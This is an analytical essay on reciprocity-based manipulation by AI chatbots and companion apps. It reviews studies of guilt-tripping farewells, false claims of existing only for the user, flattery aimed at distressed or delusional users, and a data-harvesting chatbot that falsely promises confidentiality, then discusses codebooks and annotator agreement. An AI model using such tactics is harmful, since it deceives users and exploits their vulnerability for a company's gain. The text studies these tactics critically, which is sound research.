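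Drug companies' lunches and dinners for doctors closely resemble this arrangement. The doctor chooses the drug, the patient takes it, and the patient or an insurer pays. In 2000 Ashley Wazana reviewed 29 studies and concluded that gifts from drug companies were associated with higher prescribing of the sponsor's products. These data can't establish that a meal itself caused the higher prescribing. A representative usually talks about the drug while the doctor eats, and doctors who already favour a company's products may be more willing to accept its invitations. Doctors may also prescribe the products in the hope of more invitations. The Munich experiment ruled out these explanations and still found an effect, although its participants were students choosing lotteries, without a doctor's training or duty to patients.

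Doctors seem to recognize the influence of gifts more readily in others than in themselves. In a 2001 survey by Michael Steinman and colleagues, 39 per cent of medical residents believed that gifts from drug companies affected their own prescribing, but 84 per cent thought they affected other doctors'. A doctor who wrongly believes she is unaffected has grounds for complaint too, because she may be prescribing a worse drug in return for a sandwich, which she would never have agreed to do. Her patient would have grounds for complaint even if the doctor had understood the exchange perfectly. Schmidt told the American Economic Association that gifts should be abolished in certain domains.

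## AI systems that offer favours, confidences or affection

Chatbots do a lot of useful work for people, and some also describe feelings or a personal history. In companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner, characters tell users how much they will miss them. A doctor who accepts a sandwich from a drug company may feel that she owes the company something, though it is less obvious that anyone could feel indebted to a computer program. If people do, a company could use these favours and confidences to get them to agree to requests, much as the other student used the Coke in Regan's experiment.

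### Returning a computer's favour

*How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) describes an early test with 76 people. Each participant first used a computer that appeared to search the web for information they needed. Half got very useful results and half got mediocre ones. They could then help a computer build a colour palette suited to human eyes by comparing colours for as long as they liked. Half did this on the machine that had done their search, and half moved to an identical one.

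When the search had gone well, people who stayed at the same computer worked longer and made fewer mistakes than people who moved, and they made an average of 11.0 comparisons, against 5.9 for those who moved. When it had gone badly, people who stayed did less accurate work than people who moved, which Fogg and Nass called retaliation.

Both groups had received useful information, so a good mood can't explain the first result. But participants who had just seen a computer perform well may also have expected its palette to be worth the effort. Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues note in *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop* (2012) that the participants in Fogg's research didn't explicitly report feeling beholden to the computer. Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon argued in 2000 that people apply social rules such as reciprocity to computers out of habit, without thinking of them as human. If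 so, people may return a computer's favour without believing they owe it anything.

Gerritsen and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect with students who had to rank items for surviving in a desert. A helpful version of the program gave relevant advice and awarded the student 47 points out of 50, while an unhelpful one gave irrelevant facts and 13 points. The program then asked the student to rank colours for it. The number of rankings students did was not significantly related to how helpful the program had been. However, the researchers excluded seven students who had done an exceptionally large number, which left only 54 in the analysis. If gratitude makes a few people extremely generous, excluding those students could have hidden the effect.

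According to The Star's *Study* (2021), later researchers found that people are reluctant to return an AI system's help and don't feel bad about not doing so. The evidence that people repay machines is therefore weaker than the 1997 experiment suggests.

### Confidences from a machine

Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, also found that people were more likely to reveal intimate information to a computer that first gave information about itself. Themistocleous, Pagiaslis and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure decisions*, quote one of her examples. The computer explained that it could run at up to 266 MHz but rarely got used to its full potential, because few people needed such speeds. It then asked about the user's biggest disappointment in life.

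The computer's statements to people may have been true, but a processor can't feel disappointed, and only the wording made its unused speed sound like a personal regret.

Themistocleous and colleagues ran their own experiment with 1,276 people in the UK, using online questionnaires rather than a chatbot. A fictional data company asked 18 questions, some very personal, and people could decline to answer any of them. Before each question, some participants read why the company was asking. For example, it asked how often they travelled so it could send them travel offers. Others read an irrelevant fact, such as how many countries the company operated in, and the rest read neither.

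People answered 93.3 per cent of the questions when they got an explanation, 90.9 per cent when they got an irrelevant fact and 92.0 per cent when they got nothing. The irrelevant facts made no significant difference, so being given information first was not enough alone to make people feel obliged to give some back. People may have answered slightly more often after an explanation simply because it gave them a reason to, though the researchers describe the explanations as a form of reciprocity too.

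This doesn't refute Moon's finding, since a fact about a company's offices hardly resembles a confidence. Nearly everyone also answered nearly every question, which left little room for the response rate to rise. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) cites several experiments in which users disclosed more to chatbots that disclosed things about themselves. It adds that the benefits depend on whether the chatbot's disclosure is relevant and seems appropriate.

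Disclosure can also backfire. In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), a robot told people about conversations it had supposedly had with others. Its prompts got people to talk about themselves, but people doubted that it was really sharing anything and rated it a less effective teammate.

People may respond more warmly if they think the confidences come from a person. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, 2026) reports that AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when the researchers labelled it as human. According to PsyPost's *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine*, the AI wrote more about emotions and about "itself", and people revealed more in return. Participants who believed the label were unknowingly exchanging true stories for invented ones, so they couldn't have agreed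 to the exchange.

### A chatbot that collects personal details

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether someone could deliberately use such methods to collect data. It randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots with one of four sets of instructions.

| Version | What it had instructions to do | Personal details collected | How people saw it |
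|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Chat normally | Fewest | Low risk, trusted |
| Direct | Ask for personal details at every turn | Most, level with user-benefits | Riskier and less trusted than the ordinary version |
| User-benefits | Do what the user asked, then request details | Most, level with direct | Riskier and less trusted than the ordinary version |
| Reciprocal | Help, sympathize, tell stories about other people's experiences, promise confidentiality and request details | More than ordinary, fewer than the other two | Least risky of the three that collected data, and trusted as much as the ordinary version |

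Zhan and colleagues call the reciprocal strategy the most effective, but it collected significantly less information than the direct and user-benefits versions. Its advantage was that participants never expressed discomfort in conversations with it, whereas they did in 33.6 per cent of those with the direct version and 19 per cent of those with the user-benefits version. They also lied to it less. Of 40 people who the researchers confirmed had given false details, 33 had talked to the direct or user-benefits version and only four to the reciprocal one.

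It isn't clear that reciprocity caused any of this, because the chatbot combined practical help, sympathy, stories and reassurance, and it asked questions that fitted the conversation better. The stories were most like an exchange of confidences. A few participants called them inauthentic or unnecessary, but none complained about the supportive tone.

The promise of confidentiality is more troubling than the sympathy. If a data thief ran such a chatbot, the promise would be a lie about what would happen to the information the user was deciding whether to share. Someone who revealed an illness because of that promise would have a serious complaint, even if she never felt she owed the chatbot an answer.

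People can also confide in a chatbot without believing that it cares about them. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 Americans who had perceived empathy in a chatbot. Most thought that AI could neither share their feelings nor care about them, but they still told chatbots highly sensitive things because the replies were helpful and showed a detailed understanding of their situation. This resembles telling a doctor about one's symptoms, which patients do so that the doctor can help them, not to repay her kindness.

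### Do errands create a debt?

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, can do far more for people than the computer in Fogg and Nass's experiment could. An agent might answer someone's email and book their travel for months. Researchers know very little about whether people feel indebted to such an agent, or whether that feeling would make them agree to its requests.

Zhan and colleagues' user-benefits chatbot did what people asked before requesting anything, yet it collected no more information than the direct version. This is some indirect evidence, and it suggests that the chatbot's help created little sense of debt. But the comparison is imperfect, because 54 per cent of the direct chatbots also helped people first, without being instructed to. The conversations were also short, and nobody had come to rely on the chatbot.

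Someone whose AI agent has just rescued a ruined holiday may feel grateful to it. But she may also see it as an appliance, like her washing machine, or feel that her subscription has already paid for the help.

### Affection that follows the user's mood

In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) studied emotional exchanges with companion chatbots. They extracted more than 30,000 conversations from screenshots posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023, and used a language model to score each message for emotions such as joy, love and sadness. The chatbots' replies tended to match the user's mood. When a user's message scored 0.10 higher for joy, the reply scored about 0.033 higher on average. The corresponding increases were 0.031 for love and 0.017 for sadness.

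Chu and colleagues argue that this mirroring engages the same mechanisms that make people attached to one another. That is plausible, but they measured the wording of messages, not how attached anyone felt. Two people discussing a sad film would also match each other to some extent. The screenshots are an unusual sample too, since people tend to share the conversations they find funny or shocking.

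Mirroring differs from an unrequested favour because the user usually expresses the emotion first. For seven of the eight emotions, users were more often the first to express it strongly, so the chatbots were mostly returning affection. A chatbot isn't asking for anything just by matching someone's mood, but doing so could still make a later request harder to refuse.

A chatbot can match a user's tone without caring about the user. When users sent sexual or violent messages, the chatbots played along roughly 60 to 70 per cent of the time. In one conversation, a user wrote that they would try to end their life that night, and the chatbot replied "Goodbye". The reply fit the message, but anyone who cared about the user would have tried to stop them.

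### When the user says goodbye

Some companion apps show affection to keep users from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that users said goodbye to chatbots in 11.5 to 23.2 per cent of conversations across three collections, and in more than half of those in some groups of the longest conversations. An app that earns money from advertising or subscriptions therefore often gets notice that a user is about to leave.

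The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with a character and sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers classified 200 replies from each app. They judged 59 per cent of PolyBuzz's replies manipulative, 57 per cent of Talkie's, 31 per cent of Replika's, 26.5 per cent of Character.ai's and 13.5 per cent of Chai's, an average of 37.4 per cent across these five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion app can evidently operate without them.

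The audit doesn't show why the other apps produced these responses. On Character.ai, for instance, users create many of the characters, and one written as a jealous lover may protest at a farewell even though the company never planned this.

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to Jessie, a chatbot they had modelled on these apps. Each participant then sent a farewell and received either an ordinary goodbye or one of five manipulative replies based on the audit. They could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. The table sorts the replies by what they appeal to. With the sixth tactic included, the audit shares add up to more than 100 per cent, apparently because some replies used more than one tactic.

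| Tactic | Jessie's reply | What it appeals to | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wishes the user a peaceful day | Nothing | | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Premature exit | Protests that they were just getting to know each other | A relationship | 34% | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Emotional neglect | Claims to exist only for the user and begs them to stay | A relationship and a debt | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
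| Pressure to respond | Complains that the user is going without giving an answer | Pressure | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Restraint | Describes grabbing the user's arm and forbids them to go | Pressure | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Fear of missing out | Mentions one more thing to say before the user goes | Curiosity | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

The sixth tactic in the audit was carrying on as if the user hadn't said goodbye. It made up 3 per cent of manipulative replies and is also closer to pressure than to an appeal to a relationship.

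Some of these tactics fit more than one category. Complaining that the user hasn't answered is mainly pressure, but it also relies on the courtesy people owe each other in conversation. Appealing to the fear of missing out is a kind of exchange, because the system offers something in return for staying, though the user has to stay to find out what it is.

About half of the manipulative replies in the audit appealed to a relationship, yet these kept people for the shortest time. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect of any tactic. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed when Jessie had one more thing to say. Part of the gap between this tactic and an ordinary goodbye is unsurprising, since people had to reply to hear the remaining thing, while a goodbye needs no answer. Anger led people to write more but not to stay longer, presumably because they were telling Jessie off.

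The lack of guilt may also reflect how little time people had spent with Jessie. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen. That tactic evidently doesn't need much of a relationship, but an appeal to guilt might. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for two years may find "Please don't leave" much harder to ignore.

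Even with Jessie, many people were polite. The researchers read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. The participant answered courteously in 43 per cent of them and repeated that they were leaving in 75 per cent. One reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough." People can be polite without feeling indebted, as when they apologize to a telephone salesman before hanging up. But being polite still took up their time, and a company could exploit politeness just as it could exploit guilt.

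In the last experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these replies and rated the imaginary company behind it. On a 100-point scale, their inclination to stop using the app was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after the claim to exist only for the user and 74 after the arm-grabbing. The promise of one more thing, which had kept people longest, seemed the tactic least likely to drive them away, with a score of 43, although people saw it as more manipulative than the goodbye.

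### What the AI gives

A favour from a person usually benefits the recipient and requires a sacrifice from the giver. A neighbour who drives a man to hospital at three in the morning, for example, loses sleep to get him treatment. An AI system can provide an equally real benefit, such as a correct summary of a contract, but as far as anyone knows, it doesn't give up an evening to write it. The company that pays to run the system may also have already charged the user. People tend to feel that they owe more when someone has made a sacrifice for them, so a chatbot that claims to have made one encourages more gratitude than its help warrants.

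This makes a difference to three requests that an AI system might make:

- **"I can do this if you share the file."** If a user wants a program to find the errors in her spreadsheet, it needs the spreadsheet. The request states a condition openly, and she loses only the help if she refuses. It becomes deceptive if the task doesn't require the file and the company wants it for something else.
- **"I told you my secret, now tell me yours."** A friend's secret is valuable partly because it is true and partly because telling it involves risk. A chatbot can tell thousands of users the same invented childhood memory, and none of them can embarrass it by repeating the story. A user who replies by admitting to an affair takes a real risk, because the company may store what she wrote.
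- **"After all I have done for you."** Suppose a chatbot has helped a student with chemistry all term and uses this line when she tries to cancel her subscription. The help was real, but she has paid for it, and the company will receive whatever she gives in return. A good reason to renew would be that she needs help next term, and the line doesn't mention that.

The first request is normally the least suspect of the three, because the user can judge what she is getting and why she has to give something for it. It might seem the hardest because it is the most openly conditional. With the second, the requester may give up nothing, as with the concession in the zoo experiment.

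A chatbot that shares a confidence and asks for one in return might be telling the truth. It might accurately say that it often makes mistakes with dates, which would be useful to know. But that gives the user no reason to confess a mistake of her own. Even between friends, an unrequested confidence doesn't oblige the listener to share one of equal weight.

The third would be weak even if the student did owe something. For example, the chatbot might ask her to upload her flatmate's medical letters, which aren't hers to give.

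### Users who know it is a program

Many people know that they are talking to a program and value it anyway. A man who says good night to a companion character may be no more deceived than someone who cries over a novel. He may also prefer a program for some conversations. In six studies with 3,341 people, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found that people feared negative judgment less after receiving support from AI than from a human, and that this lower fear improved their well-being.

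AI companions may appeal to people partly because they create no obligation. Someone can talk about his divorce at three in the morning without waking a friend or owing her the same attention later. If the companion then tells him that it has been lonely and deserves more of his time, it brings back the obligation he was trying to avoid.

His knowledge that the character is an AI weakens some complaints. If the character mentions a hard day at work, he has accepted this as part of the story. He may also have chosen a character who begs him to stay, and enjoy it. But he hasn't agreed to a false promise of privacy, or to a character that keeps pleading after he steps outside the story to say that he needs to sleep. Knowing that the character is an AI also doesn't make him immune to the plea. Jessie's users knew that she was an AI companion, and on average they still stayed longer when she objected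 to their leaving.

### If the feelings might be real

Cao and colleagues cite an argument that presenting an AI system as caring may be deception if the system doesn't experience empathy. Nobody can yet confirm that AI systems lack such feelings, so it is uncertain whether all their displays of affection are false.

This uncertainty doesn't make the displays trustworthy. A model trained on human writing can produce a convincing plea whether or not it feels anything, so the plea is poor evidence of distress. Some claims are false whatever the model feels, as when Jessie told nearly 200 people that she existed solely for each of them. A company that doesn't know whether its chatbot gets lonely shouldn't let it state as a fact that it does.

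Real feelings wouldn't make an AI companion's influence legitimate. The doctor in Faden, Beauchamp and King's example may really be upset, but they still called his behaviour manipulation. If a companion did suffer whenever its user logged off, the user would have a reason to be kind to it. But he could reasonably object to the company building a companion that suffers when people log off and using that suffering to keep them online.

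## Telling manipulative friendliness from ordinary friendliness in a chatbot transcript

Researchers have to label transcripts to measure how often chatbots manipulate people. They usually define the labels in a codebook, ask human annotators to apply them, and then have a language model label the messages people have no time to read. The easiest codebook to write sorts messages only by type of tactic, such as ingratiation or exchange.

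Labelling messages by type of tactic alone fails in two ways. An annotator who thinks every soft tactic is manipulative will flag a chatbot for thanking a user who spotted its mistake, while one who thinks soft tactics are harmless will pass a chatbot that tells a lonely man it exists only for him. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 friendly messages are manipulative. The first annotator flags all 1,000, and 950 of these are false alarms. The second flags none and is right 95 per cent of the time, but misses all 50 manipulative messages.

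### Six questions to ask about a friendly message

It is better to ask several narrower questions about each message and record the answers separately. Most of these questions can't be answered from the message alone.

| Question | Where to find the answer |
|---|---|
| Is the praise or claimed feeling accurate? | The model's independent judgment of the same work; occasionally the message alone |
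| Does a request follow? | The rest of the conversation |
| Is the purpose visible? | The message, if it states the purpose; otherwise the whole conversation and the company's instructions to the model |
| Is a vulnerability used? | Earlier messages and the user's own report |
| What does refusing cost? | The message, if it states a penalty; the user's own report, if the cost is guilt or unease |
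| Who gains? | The conversation and facts about how the company earns money |

An annotator's own opinion is a poor test of whether praise is accurate. If she dislikes a poem that the model rates highly, the model's praise isn't sycophantic, even if her taste is better. A better test is to show the model the same poem as a stranger's work and compare the two verdicts, as Li, Menon and colleagues did with Reddit posts. The comparison should include any criticism the model left out.

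Claims about feelings are harder to check. The message alone is enough to show that some are false, but the codebook should let annotators answer "can't tell" for others, such as a claim to have enjoyed the conversation.

Earlier messages can change the effect of a friendly remark. "Trust yourself, you know your own body" is ordinary encouragement for someone training for a marathon, but it is dangerous for a user who said twenty messages earlier that she had stopped taking her heart medication. A chatbot can also mention a vulnerability without exploiting it, for example by asking about the medication, as a friend would.

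Only the user can say whether refusing felt difficult, so a user's report is good evidence of discomfort. But users can't report an influence they didn't notice, so their denial is only weak evidence that the chatbot didn't influence them.

A request or a gain alone shouldn't count against a message. The more suspicious signs are inaccuracy, a concealed purpose, an exploited weakness and a penalty for refusing. Researchers who favour different accounts of manipulation will weigh these signs differently, but they can all use the same data if annotators record each sign separately.

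### Four invented exchanges

Nadia shows a chatbot her cover letter. The chatbot replies that her second paragraph is excellent because it gives sales figures and that her opening is vague, and it offers to help her rewrite the opening. When researchers present the letter as a stranger's, the chatbot makes the same two comments.

Ruth tells a chatbot that eleven employers have turned her down and that she feels worthless. The chatbot calls her cover letter the best it has ever read and says that someone so talented owes it to herself to buy the premium plan. When researchers show the chatbot the same letter and say a stranger wrote it, it calls the letter generic.

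Tomasz uses a chatbot to learn Spanish. It offers him a free month for completing a five-minute survey, explains that the company will use his answers to plan new courses, and adds that his lessons will continue as usual if he skips it.

Owen spends an evening writing his father's eulogy with a chatbot, which adds a poem he hadn't asked for. The next morning it says it stayed up all night thinking about his father, and asks for one small thing in return, a five-star review.

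| Question | Nadia | Ruth | Tomasz | Owen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate? | Yes | No, the model thinks the letter is generic | Yes, the terms are true | No, it didn't stay up all night |
| Request? | Only an offer of more help | Buy the premium plan | Complete a survey | Leave a five-star review |
| Purpose visible? | Yes | Partly, because the sales pitch looks like an honest assessment | Yes | Partly, because the poem looked like a kindness |
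| Vulnerability used? | No | Yes, her discouragement | No | Yes, his grief |
| Cost of refusing? | None | Seeming to give up on herself | Only the free month | Feeling ungrateful |
| Who gains? | Nadia | The company | Tomasz and the company | The company |
| Label | Legitimate | Manipulative | Legitimate | Manipulative |

Nadia and Ruth received the same type of message, praise followed by a suggestion. An annotator who saw only the message to Ruth might be suspicious of the sales pitch, but couldn't know about the eleven rejections or the model's other verdict. In Owen's case, the false claim is obvious from the second message, but his grief is clear only from the evening before.

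Small changes to these cases would alter their labels. If the chatbot had helped Owen with the eulogy and then simply asked for an honest review, he would have little to complain about. If Tomasz stood to lose his saved lessons by skipping the survey, the offer would contain a threat. If the model did assess Ruth's letter as excellent, careful annotators might disagree about whether it was manipulative to follow honest praise with a sales pitch to someone so discouraged.

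### Correcting agreement for chance

Researchers measure such disagreement by having several people label the same material. Suppose two annotators label the same 100 replies. They agree that 20 are manipulative and 60 are harmless. They disagree about the other 20, with each calling a different 10 manipulative.

They agree on 80 replies, so their observed agreement is 0.80. But some of that would happen even if they labelled at random. Each annotator calls 30 per cent of the replies manipulative and 70 per cent harmless. By chance, both would say "manipulative" 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the time and "harmless" 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the time, so chance agreement is 0.58. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the annotators achieve:

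kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure. All these measures can fall sharply when one label is rare. The table compares the example with a second set of 100 replies that has far fewer clear cases of manipulation.

| | Manipulation fairly common | Manipulation rare |
|---|---|---|
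| Both say manipulative | 20 | 2 |
| Both say harmless | 60 | 78 |
| They disagree | 20 | 20 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently, so it stays high when one label is rare. Some researchers prefer it for that reason, but it can make agreement look better than it is. When manipulation is rare in this example, at least one annotator flags 22 replies, but both flag only two of them. Researchers should publish the counts as well, because readers can't tell from an AC1 of 0.75 that the annotators rarely flag the same replies, or from a kappa of 0.05 that they often agree a reply is harmless.

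### Grand significance in delusional conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The logs contained 391,562 messages, and where the model was known, it was usually GPT-4o. The researchers wrote 28 codes and had a Gemini model apply them to each message, with the three preceding messages as context.

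Moore and colleagues use one code for positive affirmation, which includes remarks as ordinary as "Great idea". It applied to 65 per cent of chatbot messages, averaged across participants. The code is meant to describe the conversations, so this figure is not a rate of manipulation. A narrower code covers claims that the user or their ideas have historical, cosmic or spiritual importance, and explicitly excludes ordinary compliments and encouragement. The model applied this code to 37.5 per cent of chatbot messages.

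That figure is probably too high. When the researchers checked this code on 20 messages, the model had flagged 13, but a majority of the human annotators agreed on only four of those. If the same proportion held throughout the logs, the true figure would be nearer 12 per cent, though 13 messages are far too few for a reliable correction. The annotators didn't agree much with one another either. Their kappa for this code was 0.167, against 0.613 across all the codes, and all three never found grand significance in the same message.

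Even the paper's own example is hard to classify. A chatbot told a user that an idea was the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar intellectual property. One annotator could read this as a claim of world-changing insight, which the code includes, while another could read it as a statement of usefulness, which the code excludes.

Two other codes show how rare labels can lower kappa. All three annotators agreed on 80 per cent of the messages they checked for dismissing counterevidence, and on 70 per cent of those they checked for claims that other people admire the user. Kappa was still slightly below zero for both codes, because whenever all three agreed, they agreed that the behaviour was absent.

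Even a perfectly reliable code for grand significance would leave most of the six questions unanswered. Telling someone that he has founded a new branch of mathematics is almost certainly inaccurate, and especially dangerous if he is prone to delusions. But the annotators saw at most four messages, so they could easily miss a diagnosis the user had mentioned the week before. Conversations tended to continue longer after messages that ascribed grand significance, which may benefit a company, but people already absorbed in a conversation may also draw more such messages from the chatbot.

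### What the Social Sycophancy Scale measures

Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, had 877 people across three studies read conversations and rate the chatbot. The final scale has eight items, each rated from 1 to 5, in three groups:

- **Uncritical agreement:** the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, and didn't disagree with their points or question their assumptions.
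- **Obsequiousness:** it flattered the user excessively, seemed eager to please and made a priority of getting into their good graces.
- **Excitement:** it seemed enthusiastic about the conversation and excited to engage with the user.

This separation is useful because readers responded to the groups differently. In the two studies that used the final scale, people who rated a chatbot as more obsequious trusted it less (correlations of −.26 and −.34), while those who rated it as more excited trusted it more (.24 and .25). Uncritical agreement had almost no relationship with trust. Readers' distrust may therefore help identify fawning, but it won't identify a chatbot that quietly agrees with everything.

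The scale doesn't measure whether the agreement was deserved. A chatbot that supports a user who is right, and has no reason to question her assumptions, would score high on uncritical agreement. The researchers also tried items about whether the chatbot seemed sincere, but dropped them because the answers were statistically unstable.

In one study, chatbots told to flatter and agree scored much higher overall than chatbots told to challenge the user (4.09 versus 2.70). Three language models that applied the scale to 838 conversations also distinguished the two kinds easily, and Rehani and colleagues conclude that automated raters can do what people do. But people's ratings of excitement differed by only about 0.4 points between the two kinds, while the models' ratings differed by about two points. The models may have rated a chatbot higher on every item because it seemed sycophantic overall.

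### Codebooks for manipulation and sycophancy

*ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) includes one form of exchange among its tactics, "reciprocity pressure", which it defines as doing a small favour before a request to make the target feel obliged to comply. Its tactics come from the 2018 version of Noggle's encyclopedia entry and don't include flattery.

The researchers had language models write conversations between a chatbot and a user, sometimes with instructions to use a particular tactic. Seven people who labelled the conversations found manipulation in about 84 per cent of those written with such instructions, and in 10 per cent of those where the chatbot only had to be helpful. Some of the 10 per cent may be false alarms, but a chatbot can also manipulate without being told to.

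Annotators agreed fairly well on whether a conversation was manipulative at all (an alpha of 0.61), but much less on reciprocity pressure (0.29). AC1 for reciprocity pressure was 0.74, so the tactic's rarity probably explains part of the low alpha. The definition of reciprocity pressure also depends on why the chatbot did the favour. The researchers knew the reason in these conversations because they had written the instructions, but an annotator reading an ordinary transcript would have to guess it.

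*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to asking separate questions about sycophancy. Its annotators decide whether the user has expressed a belief, preference or self-image, whether the reply moves towards it, and whether this makes the reply less sound, for example by leaving out a needed correction. A reply is sycophantic only if all three answers are yes. Warmth and agreement aren't enough by themselves, so a chatbot can comfort someone about an awkward presentation and suggest improvements without being labelled sycophantic.

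Annotators can also answer "indeterminate". In one test item, a user asks whether a paragraph is elegant and the chatbot says it is, with a reservation. The item doesn't include the paragraph, so annotators can't tell whether the praise is deserved. In a trial with 48 invented exchanges, alpha was 0.46 for the question about the user, 0.64 for the reply's movement, 0.72 for its soundness and 0.67 for the final label.

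These questions suit sycophancy better than manipulation in general. Suppose a user asks only for tomorrow's weather, and the chatbot praises her exquisite taste before recommending a pair of boots. Under the rule, the reply would count as "not sycophantic" because she expressed no opinion for the chatbot to shift towards, even though it used flattery to sell boots. The rule also doesn't cover who gains or what the user would lose by refusing.

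Other datasets suggest that people find concealed influence harder to recognize than open hostility. Annotators in *MentalManip* (2024) judged whether film dialogues contained manipulation, and agreed with a kappa of 0.596. Five students answered a similar question for *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), with a kappa of 0.429. They found manipulation through anger or shaming fairly easy to label, but had trouble with denial and feigned innocence. Annotators who interpreted strategically polite remarks in *CEI* (2026) had a kappa of only 0.20.

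Using an AI judge doesn't remove the problem. *CogManip* (2026) compared an AI judge's manipulation scores with people's for 1,680 dialogues. Some people used the scale so differently from others that the researchers had to standardize the scores first. Even then, the correlation was 0.459, which means the AI judge's scores accounted for about a fifth of the variation in people's. The researchers call this strong evidence of consistency because the correlation was highly statistically significant, but with so many dialogues, even a weak correlation would be significant.

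### What high agreement can't prove

Agreement between annotators shows that they can apply a definition consistently, but a bad definition can be very easy to apply. Two annotators who flagged every "thank you" as manipulative would be wrong despite having a kappa of 1. The two coders whom De Freitas and colleagues used for companion-app farewells agreed almost perfectly, but this doesn't establish that every tactic on the study's list is manipulative.

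Shared training can also raise agreement. All of Moore and colleagues' annotators were co-authors, as were two of the three in the trial by Li, Barry and colleagues. Someone who helped write a codebook knows what its authors meant, including anything they forgot to write down.

Low agreement doesn't prove the definition is bad either, because annotators who saw only the message to Ruth might have disagreed for lack of facts. They might agree after reading the whole conversation and the model's other verdict. Researchers could test this by having people label the same message before and after seeing that context. If agreement stayed low, the definition would be the more likely cause.

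To test whether a definition picks out the right messages, researchers need evidence independent of the codebook. They could show users like Ruth what the model said about the same letter when it was presented as a stranger's, then ask whether they objected to how the model had sold them the plan. If users seldom objected to the messages that annotators had flagged and often objected to those they had passed, the definition would need changing, even if the annotators had agreed perfectly (a kappa of 1).
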